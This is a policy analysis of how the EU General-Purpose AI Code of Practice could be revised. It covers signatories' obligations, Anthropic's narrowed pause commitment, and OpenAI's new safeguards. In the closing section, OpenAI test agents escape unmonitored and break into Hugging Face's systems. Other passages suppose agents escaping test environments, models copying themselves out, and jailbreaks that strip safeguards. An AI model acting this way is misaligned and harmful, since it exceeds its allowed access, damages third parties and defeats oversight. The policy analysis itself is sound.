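|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular review, as proposed** | Two years pass | AI Office facilitates | Stakeholders and independent experts, possibly in less depth than in 2024–25 | Not fixed | New Code, adequacy assessment, providers can sign |
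| **Regular review, as adopted** | Two years at most. Earlier updates possible after changes in technology or risk, or experience with the Act | AI Office reviews and may facilitate an update | Not specified | Not specified, but the process may be streamlined | Signatories receive the new text and an invitation to sign |
| **Guidance, as proposed** | New best practice, international approaches or standards | AI Office | Not specified | Continuous | Everyone reads the Code in the light of the guidance |
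| **Guidance, as adopted** | A concept needs clarifying | AI Office, if it chooses | Not specified | Not specified | Signatories to the safety and security chapter agree to read it in accordance with the guidance |
| **Emergency update, as proposed** | Imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm | Left open | Left open, with an AI Office review afterwards | Shorter than a normal revision | Could apply immediately |
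| **Emergency update, as adopted** | No procedure in the FAQ | – | – | – | – |

The Commission accepted the review interval and the use of guidance, but its FAQ includes no emergency route and almost nothing about consultation. A company can therefore predict roughly when the AI Office will review the Code and that signing a new version will be optional, but not how long it will have to comment on one.

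The history of the first Code gives some idea of how much time and work a streamlined process might save. Digital Policy Alert dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, the second to 19 December and the third to 11 March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July and the adequacy finding on 1 August, eight and a half months after the first draft. The drafters had to read 427 stakeholder submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

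Some stages of the process were quick. The second draft came five weeks after the first, the written comment period on the third lasted less than three weeks, and the adequacy finding took three weeks. If a revision needed only one draft, five weeks of comments and rewriting, and a three-week adequacy assessment, it could take about two months.

That estimate is probably too optimistic for a contested subject. The longest interval in the first process was the four months between the third draft and the final text, when the main structure already existed and the drafters were trying to settle the remaining points. Having fewer consultation rounds would not remove that difficulty. It would also give civil society organisations fewer chances to object to a weaker text, and Marcus complained of dilution even though the first process had several rounds.

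A streamlined process would work best for changes that few people dispute, such as fixing a definition that companies had found unworkable. Using it to add a new compulsory risk would save little time, and the people it left out would have good reason to distrust the result.

### Whether the Code needs an emergency route

Even a two-month revision might be too slow for the kind of threat the drafters had in mind. Suppose researchers publish a technique that removes the safeguards from most leading models, and those models then give useful help to people trying to make a pathogen. With an emergency update, the AI Office could tell all signatories on the same day to test for the technique within 48 hours and restrict any model that failed.

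Every signatory would have the same deadline, so no company would lose customers by being the first to restrict its product. The chairs' conditions would also limit abuse, since the chairs wanted such updates to be very rare and had proposed in March that the AI Office confirm afterwards that each one had been needed.

On the other hand, a company that signs the Code agrees to a particular text. If the AI Office could add measures with immediate effect, signing would mean accepting any later measures in advance, even though the Commission calls the Code voluntary. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but an update could still put a company in breach of the Code before it had time to review the changes. That possibility alone might lead some companies to leave or never sign, and Meta's refusal to sign shows that a large developer is willing to stay outside.

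This objection is sound in principle, but the AI Office might be able to get consent quickly. The chairs wrote the safety and security chapter assuming that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The Office could send a one-page amendment to that many companies and ask for signatures within a day or two.

The adequacy assessment might take longer than the signatures because it requires an opinion from the AI Board, which meets only every few months. The Board could presumably give an urgent opinion in writing, however. Until the Commission had assessed the amendment, signatories could not be certain that following it would count as evidence of compliance with the Act.

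A bigger weakness is that an emergency update would apply only to companies that had signed the Code. If a company's model is dangerous, the Commission can use its enforcement powers against that company directly, whether or not it has signed. Those powers took effect more than a year after the chairs wrote their statement, so the case for emergency updates is weaker now than it was then.

The argument for an emergency route is still fairly good when the same threat affects many models at once, as in the pathogen example. Without one, the Commission would have to deal with each company separately. Guidance would be faster, but it can only explain measures that signatories have already accepted. Those measures would achieve much of what an emergency update would, since signatories must already take serious incidents into account and reassess their Frameworks when they have reason to doubt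 them. An emergency update would add a common test and deadline, which could matter a great deal if companies were waiting to see what their competitors did.

The most workable compromise is probably for signatories to consent to emergency measures in advance. A revised Code could commit them to follow such measures for a limited period, perhaps 60 days, if the Commission finds an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm. After that, the measures would lapse for any company that had not signed them. Companies would know in advance the most that the AI Office could ask of them, and the Office could act within hours. Signatories would first have to accept the clause in an ordinary review, though, because adding it would require revising the Code.

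### When the first review is due

The Commission's FAQ does not state when the two-year period began. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 10 July 2025 as the publication date. If the period began then, the first review would be due by 10 July 2027. If it began with the adequacy finding, the review would be due by 1 August 2027. The FAQ also gives no start date for the review and no timetable for its stages.

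It is also unclear whether the AI Office has to finish the review by the summer of 2027 or only start it. To finish by July after another nine-month process, the Office would have had to start in October 2026. Even a six-month process would have to begin in January 2027, when the Commission will have had its enforcement powers for only five months and may have little experience using them. If the Office instead starts in July 2027 and takes nine months, the new text will arrive in the spring of 2028, almost three years after the original, whereas OpenAI's models went from "High" to "Critical" in cyber capability in seven months.

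Either date would be awkward for companies with models released before August 2025, which must comply with the Act by 2 August 2027. A company that uses the Code to make those models comply may finish just as the AI Office publishes a replacement or begins to write one.

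## What a new version means for companies that signed the old one

The revised Code, which the AI Office will finish in 2027 or later, will not automatically bind the 22 companies that signed all or part of the July 2025 Code. In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission (2025) says that signatories will receive any update "for their consideration", with an invitation to sign it. They may also withdraw at any time. The Commission has not explained what happens to a signatory that neither signs the update nor withdraws.

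### Why a new version needs a new signature

The preamble to the European Commission's third draft contained the same rule, but the drafters left it out of the final transparency and safety chapters, so the FAQ is now its basis.

Signing also suggests that a company consents only to the text it signed. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere" to the Code. The AI Office could reply that companies agreed to the Code as it develops over time, but then it would have no reason to invite them to sign again.

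Signatories' consent matters because the Commission judges them by the Code. If the AI Office could add measures on its own, companies could be judged by measures they hadn't accepted. Guidance can affect how signatories read the existing measures without a new signature, but it can't add new ones.

The drawback is that a company can keep the old text by ignoring the invitation. The Commission could instead treat silence after, say, 90 days as acceptance. More companies would move to the new version, but some might do so without noticing, and a signature no executive gave would be a poor basis for accusing a company of breaking its promises.

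A better way to avoid refusals to sign a new version is to find out early which changes companies would reject. The European Commission says that signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Its job is to help companies apply the Code coherently, not to revise it, but the Office could also use its meetings to find this out.

### Three companies and one revision

Suppose version 2 appears in late 2027. It leaves the copyright chapter unchanged and adds a few entries to the Model Documentation Form. In the safety and security chapter, a new measure requires companies to test whether their AI agents can break out of a closed test environment. The Commission finds version 2 adequate.

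Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies that each have one model with systemic risk. All three signed all of version 1 in 2025. Alder now signs all of version 2, Birch signs only its transparency and copyright chapters, and Cedar stays with version 1.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commitments it holds** | All of version 2 | Version 2 on transparency and copyright. Possibly version 1 on safety and security | All of version 1 |
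| **How it can show compliance** | By keeping to version 2 | By keeping to version 2 for Article 53. For Article 55, through its own evidence, unless version 1 still counts | By keeping to version 1 if that text is still adequate, otherwise through its own evidence |
| **What more the AI Office may ask** | Little beyond checks on version 2 and questions about particular incidents | An explanation of its safety measures, more information and access to its model | Why it does not carry out the new test. If version 1 no longer counts, the same as Birch, but for all three chapters |

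Alder has the clearest position. Its new signature presumably replaces the old one, although the Commission hasn't said so. Alder will still have to answer questions. Uuk reported in November 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more information about how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Even perfect adherence to the Code doesn't guarantee that Alder complies with the Act. In the Commission's published text, the objectives of the transparency chapter include the caveat that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

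Birch has signed two of the three chapters, but the one it did not sign contains ten of the twelve commitments in version 1. xAI is the only company on the Commission's list with a partial signature. Birch's omission is more serious than xAI's because the chapter Birch did not sign covers the evaluation and security of the most capable models. According to Mätzler, providers of such models already received additional questions about Article 55 in the first formal requests for information. Birch could expect further questions throughout the life of its model, including about modifications it makes after release.

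Birch might argue that it never withdrew from the safety and security chapter of version 1, so it can still rely on it. The FAQ covers companies that leave out part of one text but doesn't address combining chapters from two versions. The argument has some basis, since each chapter has its own authors and the Commission assessed them against different duties. But combining chapters would let a company appear among the signatories of version 2 while avoiding the hardest part of the revision. If the Commission allowed it, the public list would have to show which version of each chapter a company had signed.

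Even if the Commission refused, Birch could keep carrying out the old safety measures and present them as its own means of compliance. Its gap analysis would then mainly have to cover the new test. Birch probably couldn't sign the new chapter without accepting that test, because companies sign the general-purpose Code by whole chapters. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) has a similar rule for a separate code on labelling such content, under which organisations may sign one of the two sections but can't pick individual commitments.

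Cedar remains committed to version 1 unless it withdraws. If it did, it would lose the benefits of signing but keep all its duties under the Act. The European Commission's FAQ on the general-purpose Code gives signatories the right to withdraw but doesn't set out a procedure. For withdrawal from the labelling code, the Commission asks for a letter from an executive at the same level as the one who signed.

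Staying with version 1 would protect Cedar less than it might expect. Once Alder and others routinely test whether agents can escape, the AI Office could treat that practice as part of the state of the art that Article 55 requires. Cedar could not safely defend itself by saying that its version of the Code did not include the test. The Code's third draft addressed this defence by having signatories recognise that a missing measure does not relieve them of responsibility for assessing and reducing systemic risks.

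If Cedar's answers were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq, and an incorrect or misleading answer could lead to a fine. Version 2 would therefore influence Cedar without binding it. But Cedar would have to work out how much of version 2 the AI Office expected it to match, while Alder would know from the text what test to run.

### Whether version 1 remains adequate

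Cedar's position depends heavily on the adequacy finding of August 2025. No published text says whether that finding still holds once the Commission finds a second version adequate. There are at least four ways to handle this question.

The Commission could leave the old finding in place until it has a separate reason to withdraw it. This fits the law best, since a better text would not by itself stop version 1 from covering the Act's duties. Companies could also take their time deciding whether to sign the new version. But those that signed the stricter text would bear costs their competitors avoided, and the AI Office would have to supervise companies against two texts, and later perhaps three.

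It could instead end the old finding on the day it approves version 2. Every company would then be judged against the same version. However, a company that signed a week late would spend that week without a recognised way to show compliance, and Cedar would be under strong pressure while it considered the new text.

Another possibility is to announce an end date for version 1, perhaps a year after the new finding. Companies could plan for it, and the AI Office would know when it could stop supervising against the old text. But the Commission would need a legal explanation for why version 1 would no longer cover the Act's duties after that date. That would be easy if the revision fixed a serious omission, but much harder if it only clarified definitions and shortened a form.

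The last approach is to decide chapter by chapter. In the example, the copyright chapter hasn't changed, so the Commission could carry over the finding and the signatures for it. The transparency chapter would need a short transition and the safety and security chapter a longer one. The public list would become more complicated, and some companies, like Birch, would end up with chapters from different years. Still, this is the most sensible of the four approaches because companies would have to reconsider only what has changed. The Commission would also have a specific reason for ending each part of the old finding.

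Whichever approach the Commission takes, it can avoid a gap between the two versions by collecting signatures for version 2 before the adequacy assessment and making them conditional on a positive result, as it did for the labelling code. Alder could then sign early and remain under version 1 until version 2 passed the assessment.

### How long a transition should last

The closest precedent for a transition is the good-faith treatment of the first signatories. The Commission acknowledged in its FAQ that they might need time, for example to carry out the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6. If a company had not carried out everything immediately after signing, the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider it to have broken its commitments.

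The FAQ gives no end date for this leniency, but in practice it lasted about a year, until the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler takes the first requests for information as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to be ready, whether they have signed the Code or comply in another way.

The Commission was lenient in 2025 because the Code had only just appeared, and that reason would apply equally to version 2. But the Commission had no power to fine anyone then, so it gave up little by being lenient. After a revision, it would be choosing not to use a power it had. Signatories would also have less to do, since they should already have carried out version 1. The 2025 policy helped companies that had signed but not finished, so the same policy would help Alder while it built the new test, but it wouldn't help Cedar.

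The simplest option is for the AI Office to repeat its promise of good faith. It could then be more patient with a company rebuilding the security of its data centres than with one that was late completing a form. The weakness is the phrase "not necessarily", because a company could find out only afterwards whether the Office thought it had been quick enough.

A fixed transition period for the whole text, such as six or twelve months, would give companies and supervisors the same date, but it would be too long for some measures and too short for others. If the period were long, new measures could be out of date before anyone had to carry them out.

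The drafters could also set a deadline for each new measure, for instance one month for a changed form, four months for a new evaluation and a year for physical security. This would take more work, and companies would lobby over every date. But they would see the deadlines before deciding whether to sign, and the AI Office could check progress as each one passed. It would probably be worth it if the revision contained only a few new measures. An allowance for good faith could then cover unexpected difficulties, such as a shortage of outside evaluators.

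Articles 53 and 55 would still apply under all of these options. If Alder's model posed an unacceptable risk during the transition, the Commission could still use its powers under the Act against it.

### Models already on the market

Suppose Alder released its model in March 2027, months before version 2 appeared. If Alder then signs version 2, no published text settles which version applies to that model.

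One answer is that each model stays under the version in force when the company released it. Alder made its decisions under version 1 and may no longer be able to supply some of what version 2 requires. For example, the new form might require details about training that Alder never recorded. The Act itself set a later deadline for models already on the market.

A model's danger depends on what people can do with it today. An older model may have far more users than its successor, and new tools can make it more capable than it was at release. Companies might also present a major upgrade as a new edition of an old model to stay under the old version of the code.

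At the other extreme, version 2 could apply to every model from the day a company signs, or from the end of the transition. All models would then follow one set of rules, and none could stay under the 2025 text permanently. But companies might delay signing until they retired their older models, which would keep those models under version 1 for longer.

A new version should probably treat what a company does before release separately from what it does continuously. Alder's documents and pre-release tests would remain under version 1, while version 2 would govern its monitoring, security and incident reporting for the same model. If Alder substantially upgraded the model, it would run the new tests then. The transparency chapter already works similarly, since a signatory updates a model's documentation when relevant information changes and keeps the earlier versions.

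The labelling rules offer another precedent. According to the Commission's page on the labelling code, the EU's legislators agreed to give providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four months, until 2 December, to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Nobody has to label content that was already public before August.

If version 2 added the agent test because of a serious incident, however, waiting for Alder's next upgrade might leave the most relevant model untested for a year. The drafters could prevent this by naming the few new tests that companies must also run on existing models.

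### The disinformation code's record

The European Union has already changed one voluntary code after companies signed it. Platforms, advertisers and others agreed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and substantially rewrote it in 2022. In 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The rewritten code of 2022 had more signatories and more commitments, according to the Transparency Centre, the code's official website. By January 2025 it had 40 signatories, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025). They included large platforms, advertising companies, fact-checkers and campaign groups such as Democracy Reporting International itself, which joined in 2023. X left in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking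 commitments*.

The conversion changed very little of the text, but its legal consequences were larger. The Transparency Centre describes technical amendments and minimal changes to the preamble. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice* explains that, under the Digital Services Act, full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risks, and the largest platforms' commitments become part of their annual independent audit.

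All the major platforms except X agreed to convert the Code of Practice on Disinformation into a Code of Conduct, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. The conversion took effect on 1 July 2025, and the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports* shows that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were still reporting as signatories afterwards.

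These four companies remained signatories but committed to far fewer measures. The code lets each signatory choose its measures, of which there are 128 according to the Transparency Centre's *The Code*. Democracy Reporting International counts four commitments as additional measures, making 132. It compares what the platforms chose in 2022 with the documents the Commission published on 22 January 2025. Across eleven services, the average fell from about 77 measures to 53, a drop of 31%. The table adds up Democracy Reporting International's figures for each company's services.

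| Company | Services counted | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change | Main promises dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% | All fact-checking measures at LinkedIn and Bing. Nearly all of Bing's measures against manipulative behaviour |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | All political advertising measures, and some on fact-checking |
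| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% | All fact-checking and political advertising measures |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% | Support for a shared store of fact-checks, and tools for judging sources |

Fact-checking commitments fell the most proportionally, with the average service keeping 2.4 of the 12 measures, down from 6.6. Political advertising fell from 9.5 to 4.3 of 28, and support for researchers from 7.5 to 3.5 of 14. Every platform dropped the commitment to develop and fund an independent body that would help researchers get access to data. The companies kept most of the measures on running the code itself, such as those on its taskforce, and the average for this group fell only from 6.0 to 5.7.

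Some of the remaining promises were conditional. Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures but said it would keep assessing whether they should apply to Facebook and Instagram. TikTok would honour certain fact-checking commitments only if other signatories with similar services did the same.

Companies cannot reduce their commitments in this way under the general-purpose Code, because they can sign or refuse only whole chapters. A company that objected to one new measure in version 2 would have to accept it or refuse the entire safety and security chapter, which may make companies more likely to drop the chapter altogether. Companies signed the Code in 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. They would be signing version 2 after the Commission had gained that power, so even a modest revision could prompt them to reconsider measures it left unchanged.

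## The parts of the Code that change without a new text, and how companies have used them

A company's duties under the July 2025 text of the Code change over time even without a revision, because many measures in the safety and security chapter depend on things outside the text, such as current research or what the company's newest model can do. Other measures contain a list, a number or a condition that only a revision can change.

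### The parts that move

The phrase "state of the art" is the most important part of the Code that can change in meaning without a new text. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate a model, work out how it could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe that harm is, and check whether safeguards withstand people trying to defeat them. They must also elicit the model's abilities, which means getting it to show everything it can do during a test. In 2025 an evaluator might have tested hacking skills by giving a set of tasks to one AI agent. If researchers later showed that a team of cooperating agents completed far more of the tasks, a company that still tested a single agent would probably no longer satisfy the chapter. A company may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules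 out the risk.

The drafters changed who decides what counts as state of the art. Under the European Commission's third draft, the AI Office could have settled the question by issuing guidance that confirmed some methods and listed others as insufficient. The final glossary defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of systemic-risk models accept as best at the time. The final definition doesn't mention the AI Office, so a company chooses its own methods, records its reasons under Measure 10.1, and shows the record to the Office on request. If the Office disagrees, it has to argue from research or from what other companies do, although the chapter's recital on interpretation still gives the Office's guidance some weight.

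The draft's version would have been more predictable for companies, since they could have checked a list. But the Office would have had to update the list, and the chairs who wrote the chapter thought it lacked the staff to keep up with frontier AI. A test that the Office had confirmed in 2025 might still have counted in 2027, even if researchers had since found flaws in it. The final definition avoids that problem but leads to more disputes, in which the company will usually know more about its own tests than the Office does. The final definition also makes it harder for companies to lower the standard together. If every provider dropped an expensive test, best practice might weaken, but the work of universities and government institutes would still count as research.

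Signatories must also update their Model Reports, the documents that justify the release of a particular model. Each report lists the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would fail. The signatory must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools or more computing power, if a similar model is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or if evaluation methods improve materially. For its most capable models, the signatory must send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will replace the old one within a month, or the model is at least as safe as one the signatory has already assessed. If the signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

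Each signatory also compiles its own list of systemic risks in addition to the four that the Code specifies, drawing on examples such as major accidents, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. It must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and other bodies that the Office endorses for this purpose. The Office could therefore make every signatory consider a new danger, such as collusion between agents from different companies, by issuing one public warning. But a signatory may still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

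Each signatory also sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it is defending against, and the goal has to reflect the current and expected capabilities of its models. If a foreign intelligence service would find a company's next model worth stealing, the company should include that service. The security chapter lists specific protections, such as encrypting a model's parameters and keeping the keys on a dedicated chip, but a company may replace a listed technique with another that achieves the same objective and explain the choice in its Model Report. The Code therefore doesn't need revising when a listed technique becomes obsolete.

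A recital extends the same idea to safety. Under it, a provider's method should count as an advance in the state of the art, and be considered for wider adoption, when the provider demonstrates equal or better results by more efficient means. Companies have an incentive to find more efficient methods, and one company's success can eventually raise expectations for the others. However, the provider has to demonstrate the results, not just claim that its method is more modern.

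### The parts that stay fixed

The table shows the main provisions that do not adjust themselves, how each could become wrong, and what the drafters would have to rewrite.

| Fixed part | How it could become wrong | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Four specified systemic risks | Another risk becomes serious enough that every provider should assess it, or one of the four proves unfounded | The list in Appendix 1.4 |
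| First incident reports within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI agents cause harm and spread it within hours | Measure 9.3 |
| Framework assessment every 12 months, Model Report update every six | Capabilities advance so fast that a scheduled report is out of date when it arrives | Measures 1.3 and 7.6 |
| Minimum outside attacker: a group comparable to ten professionals, with several months and up to €1 million | AI tools let a group with that budget do far more damage | The glossary entry on "non-state external threats" |
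| No security commitment for a model less capable than one that anybody can download | The weaker model still needs protection from sabotage | The exemption in Commitment 6 |
| A model released before the chapter's publication can serve as a safe reference for later ones | The older model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone knew | Appendix 2.1, and the six-month grace period in Appendix 2.2 |

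The list of four risks matters most because a signatory cannot dismiss any of them as irrelevant to its model. For each of the four, it must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. For other risks, it can use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. A company can choose to treat a fifth risk as strictly, but only a revision can require all signatories to do so. The four definitions are broad enough to cover some new developments. Loss of control already includes risks from a model that creates or improves other AI models on its own, so the automation of AI research probably wouldn't need a new entry.

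Numbers are less flexible, but several of them are only minimums. The Security Goal must cover the €1 million attacker and any other attacker the company expects, so an outdated figure doesn't excuse a company that ignores a stronger attacker. The annual Framework assessment is also a minimum, because particular events require further assessments. But a company that reports a serious cybersecurity breach on the fifth day has met the reporting deadline, even if the AI Office needed to know on the first.

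The effect of the security exemption changes even though its wording stays the same. Each time a developer releases a stronger downloadable model, more of the weaker models that companies keep private fall outside Commitment 6, without anyone deciding that they no longer need protection. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But the exemption also removes Commitment 6's protections against sabotage of training and attempts by a model to copy itself out of the company's systems. The wording doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at hacking, but the drafters could fix this fairly easily.

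The safe reference rule can let a company skip an independent external evaluation of a new model if it resembles an older one that the company regards as safe. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. The benchmarks must be state of the art, so the comparison changes as benchmarks improve. On an outdated test, a much better model could appear equal to the older one because both scored almost 100%. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped. That is probably too long if the older model lost its status because someone found a new way to make such models dangerous.

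### How a signatory changes its own Framework

Between its yearly reviews, a signatory must reassess its Framework whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework, or its adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Measure 1.3 gives three examples:

- The company will develop its models differently, in a way that could foreseeably make the risks of at least one model unacceptable.
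- A serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks of at least one of its models are unacceptable.
- The risks of a model have changed or are likely to change materially, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or the model has gained new capabilities.

The second example covers incidents with "similar models", including competitors' models. If one company's agent escapes from a test environment, other companies with comparable agents may have to reassess their Frameworks, even if their own models have had no incidents.

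In the assessment, the company examines whether its processes suit the risks, looking 12 months ahead, and whether it has followed its own Framework. It records every departure since the last assessment, with the reasons. If it finds a risk of future departures, it has to plan how to prevent them. It then updates the Framework "without undue delay" and explains the changes in a changelog.

Measure 1.4 gives a company five business days to send the AI Office the unredacted update after confirming it, meaning after it has all its internal approvals. If a near miss occurs on 1 March 2027 and the board approves a new Framework on 20 April, the company has until 27 April to send it, eight weeks after the near miss. The Office has no right to approve the changes beforehand. It can use its powers under the Act if it objects, but by then the company may already be working under the new Framework.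 The company has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Copying the chapter's requirements into a company document doesn't produce a state-of-the-art Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on the Code to write *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. The sample includes sections on model reports, their updates and responsibility for risk, but METR warns that it doesn't consider the sample state of the art.

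### Anthropic narrows its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes Claude and has signed the whole Code, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. This voluntary policy consisted of if-then promises. If a model could, for example, give substantial help in making a biological weapon, the company would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had promised from the start to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

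Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay a model, but only in limited circumstances.

Under its policy, Anthropic would delay if it had, or was about to have, a "highly capable" model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The policy defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic would also delay if every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures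 and Anthropic's were weaker. If a single competitor adopted a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it, but wouldn't necessarily delay anything.

In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It will publish Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and it will publicly grade its progress toward those goals. An outside reviewer must examine any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model.

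Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it might need for later models could be impossible for one company to provide, and it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security for model parameters "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

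The central argument was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

That argument is serious, but it's a weak reason for giving up the promise in February 2026. Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". It also admitted that it would often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applied, so outsiders would have little chance of checking its decision. Ambiguous test results are a better argument against rigid thresholds than against pausing. When earlier results were ambiguous, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

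Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised California's new AI transparency law, SB 53, because companies could no longer quietly abandon their safety commitments as models improved or competition intensified. Anthropic abandoned its own pledge openly, publishing the new text and a long explanation, but the main reason it gave was the pressure it had warned about.

### Which document the Code covers

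Anthropic uses documents other than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and its February announcement listed that framework among the documents it uses to address requirements such as the EU's. Anthropic can therefore change the Responsible Scaling Policy without an update under Measure 1.3, provided that its compliance documents and actual practice don't change with it.

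Anthropic's voluntary policy, which it controlled, became weaker, while the compliance framework it wrote for regulators covered at least as much as before. Anthropic's December announcement said the framework covered cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control by AI. By July 2026 Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation, the remaining risk specified in the Code. The framework may already have covered it in December, but the Code's fixed list is a likely reason it was included. The voluntary policy has thresholds for only three subjects: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

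OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires, is still the basis of its approach, as OpenAI (2026) said on 28 May. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code.

Keeping separate documents is reasonable, since a company may want to promise more than the law requires, but it makes changes harder to follow. Someone who reads that a company has "rewritten its safety framework" has to find out which document it changed and whether the version held by the AI Office changed too.

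### Whether Measure 4.2 still requires a pause

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must reduce them before proceeding. The measure makes no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. By signing the chapter, Anthropic made a broader promise to hold back a dangerous model than the one left in its own policy.

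The promise is only as strong as the definition of "acceptable" that the company writes for itself under Measure 4.1. Could Anthropic include its argument about competitors in that definition?

There is some support for considering competitors when judging a model's risk. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with poor safeguards, one more model may add little danger, and the chapter uses similar reasoning when it exempts models weaker than a downloadable one from the security commitment. But Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on the capabilities of the company's own model, which don't shrink when a competitor catches up. The claim that a careful company should stay at the frontier to do safety research concerns the benefits of proceeding, not whether the model's risks are acceptable. The better reading is that a company may consider competitors when it estimates how much harm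 its model would add, but can't use their conduct to justify a risk it would otherwise reject.

Version 3.0 might even help the AI Office to enforce this. Anthropic promises to say in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the existing danger. If the argument that a model adds little danger plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report must be approved by the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. If Anthropic called the absolute risk high in a Risk Report, the Office could ask how the company had judged it acceptable in the Model Report for the same model.

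### OpenAI's new rules after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI announced its changes on 18 August 2026, a month after agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the breach as a reason for stronger safeguards throughout training, along with preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be "Critical" in cyber capability. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach.

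OpenAI had already begun to change its practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then introduced isolated environments, restrictions on network access and continuous security testing. It also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI made detailed monitoring of a model's output compulsory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing power. It also reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

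Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the existing version committed the company to pausing development when a model reached Critical, so that it could work out further safeguards. The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had shown how urgent they were.

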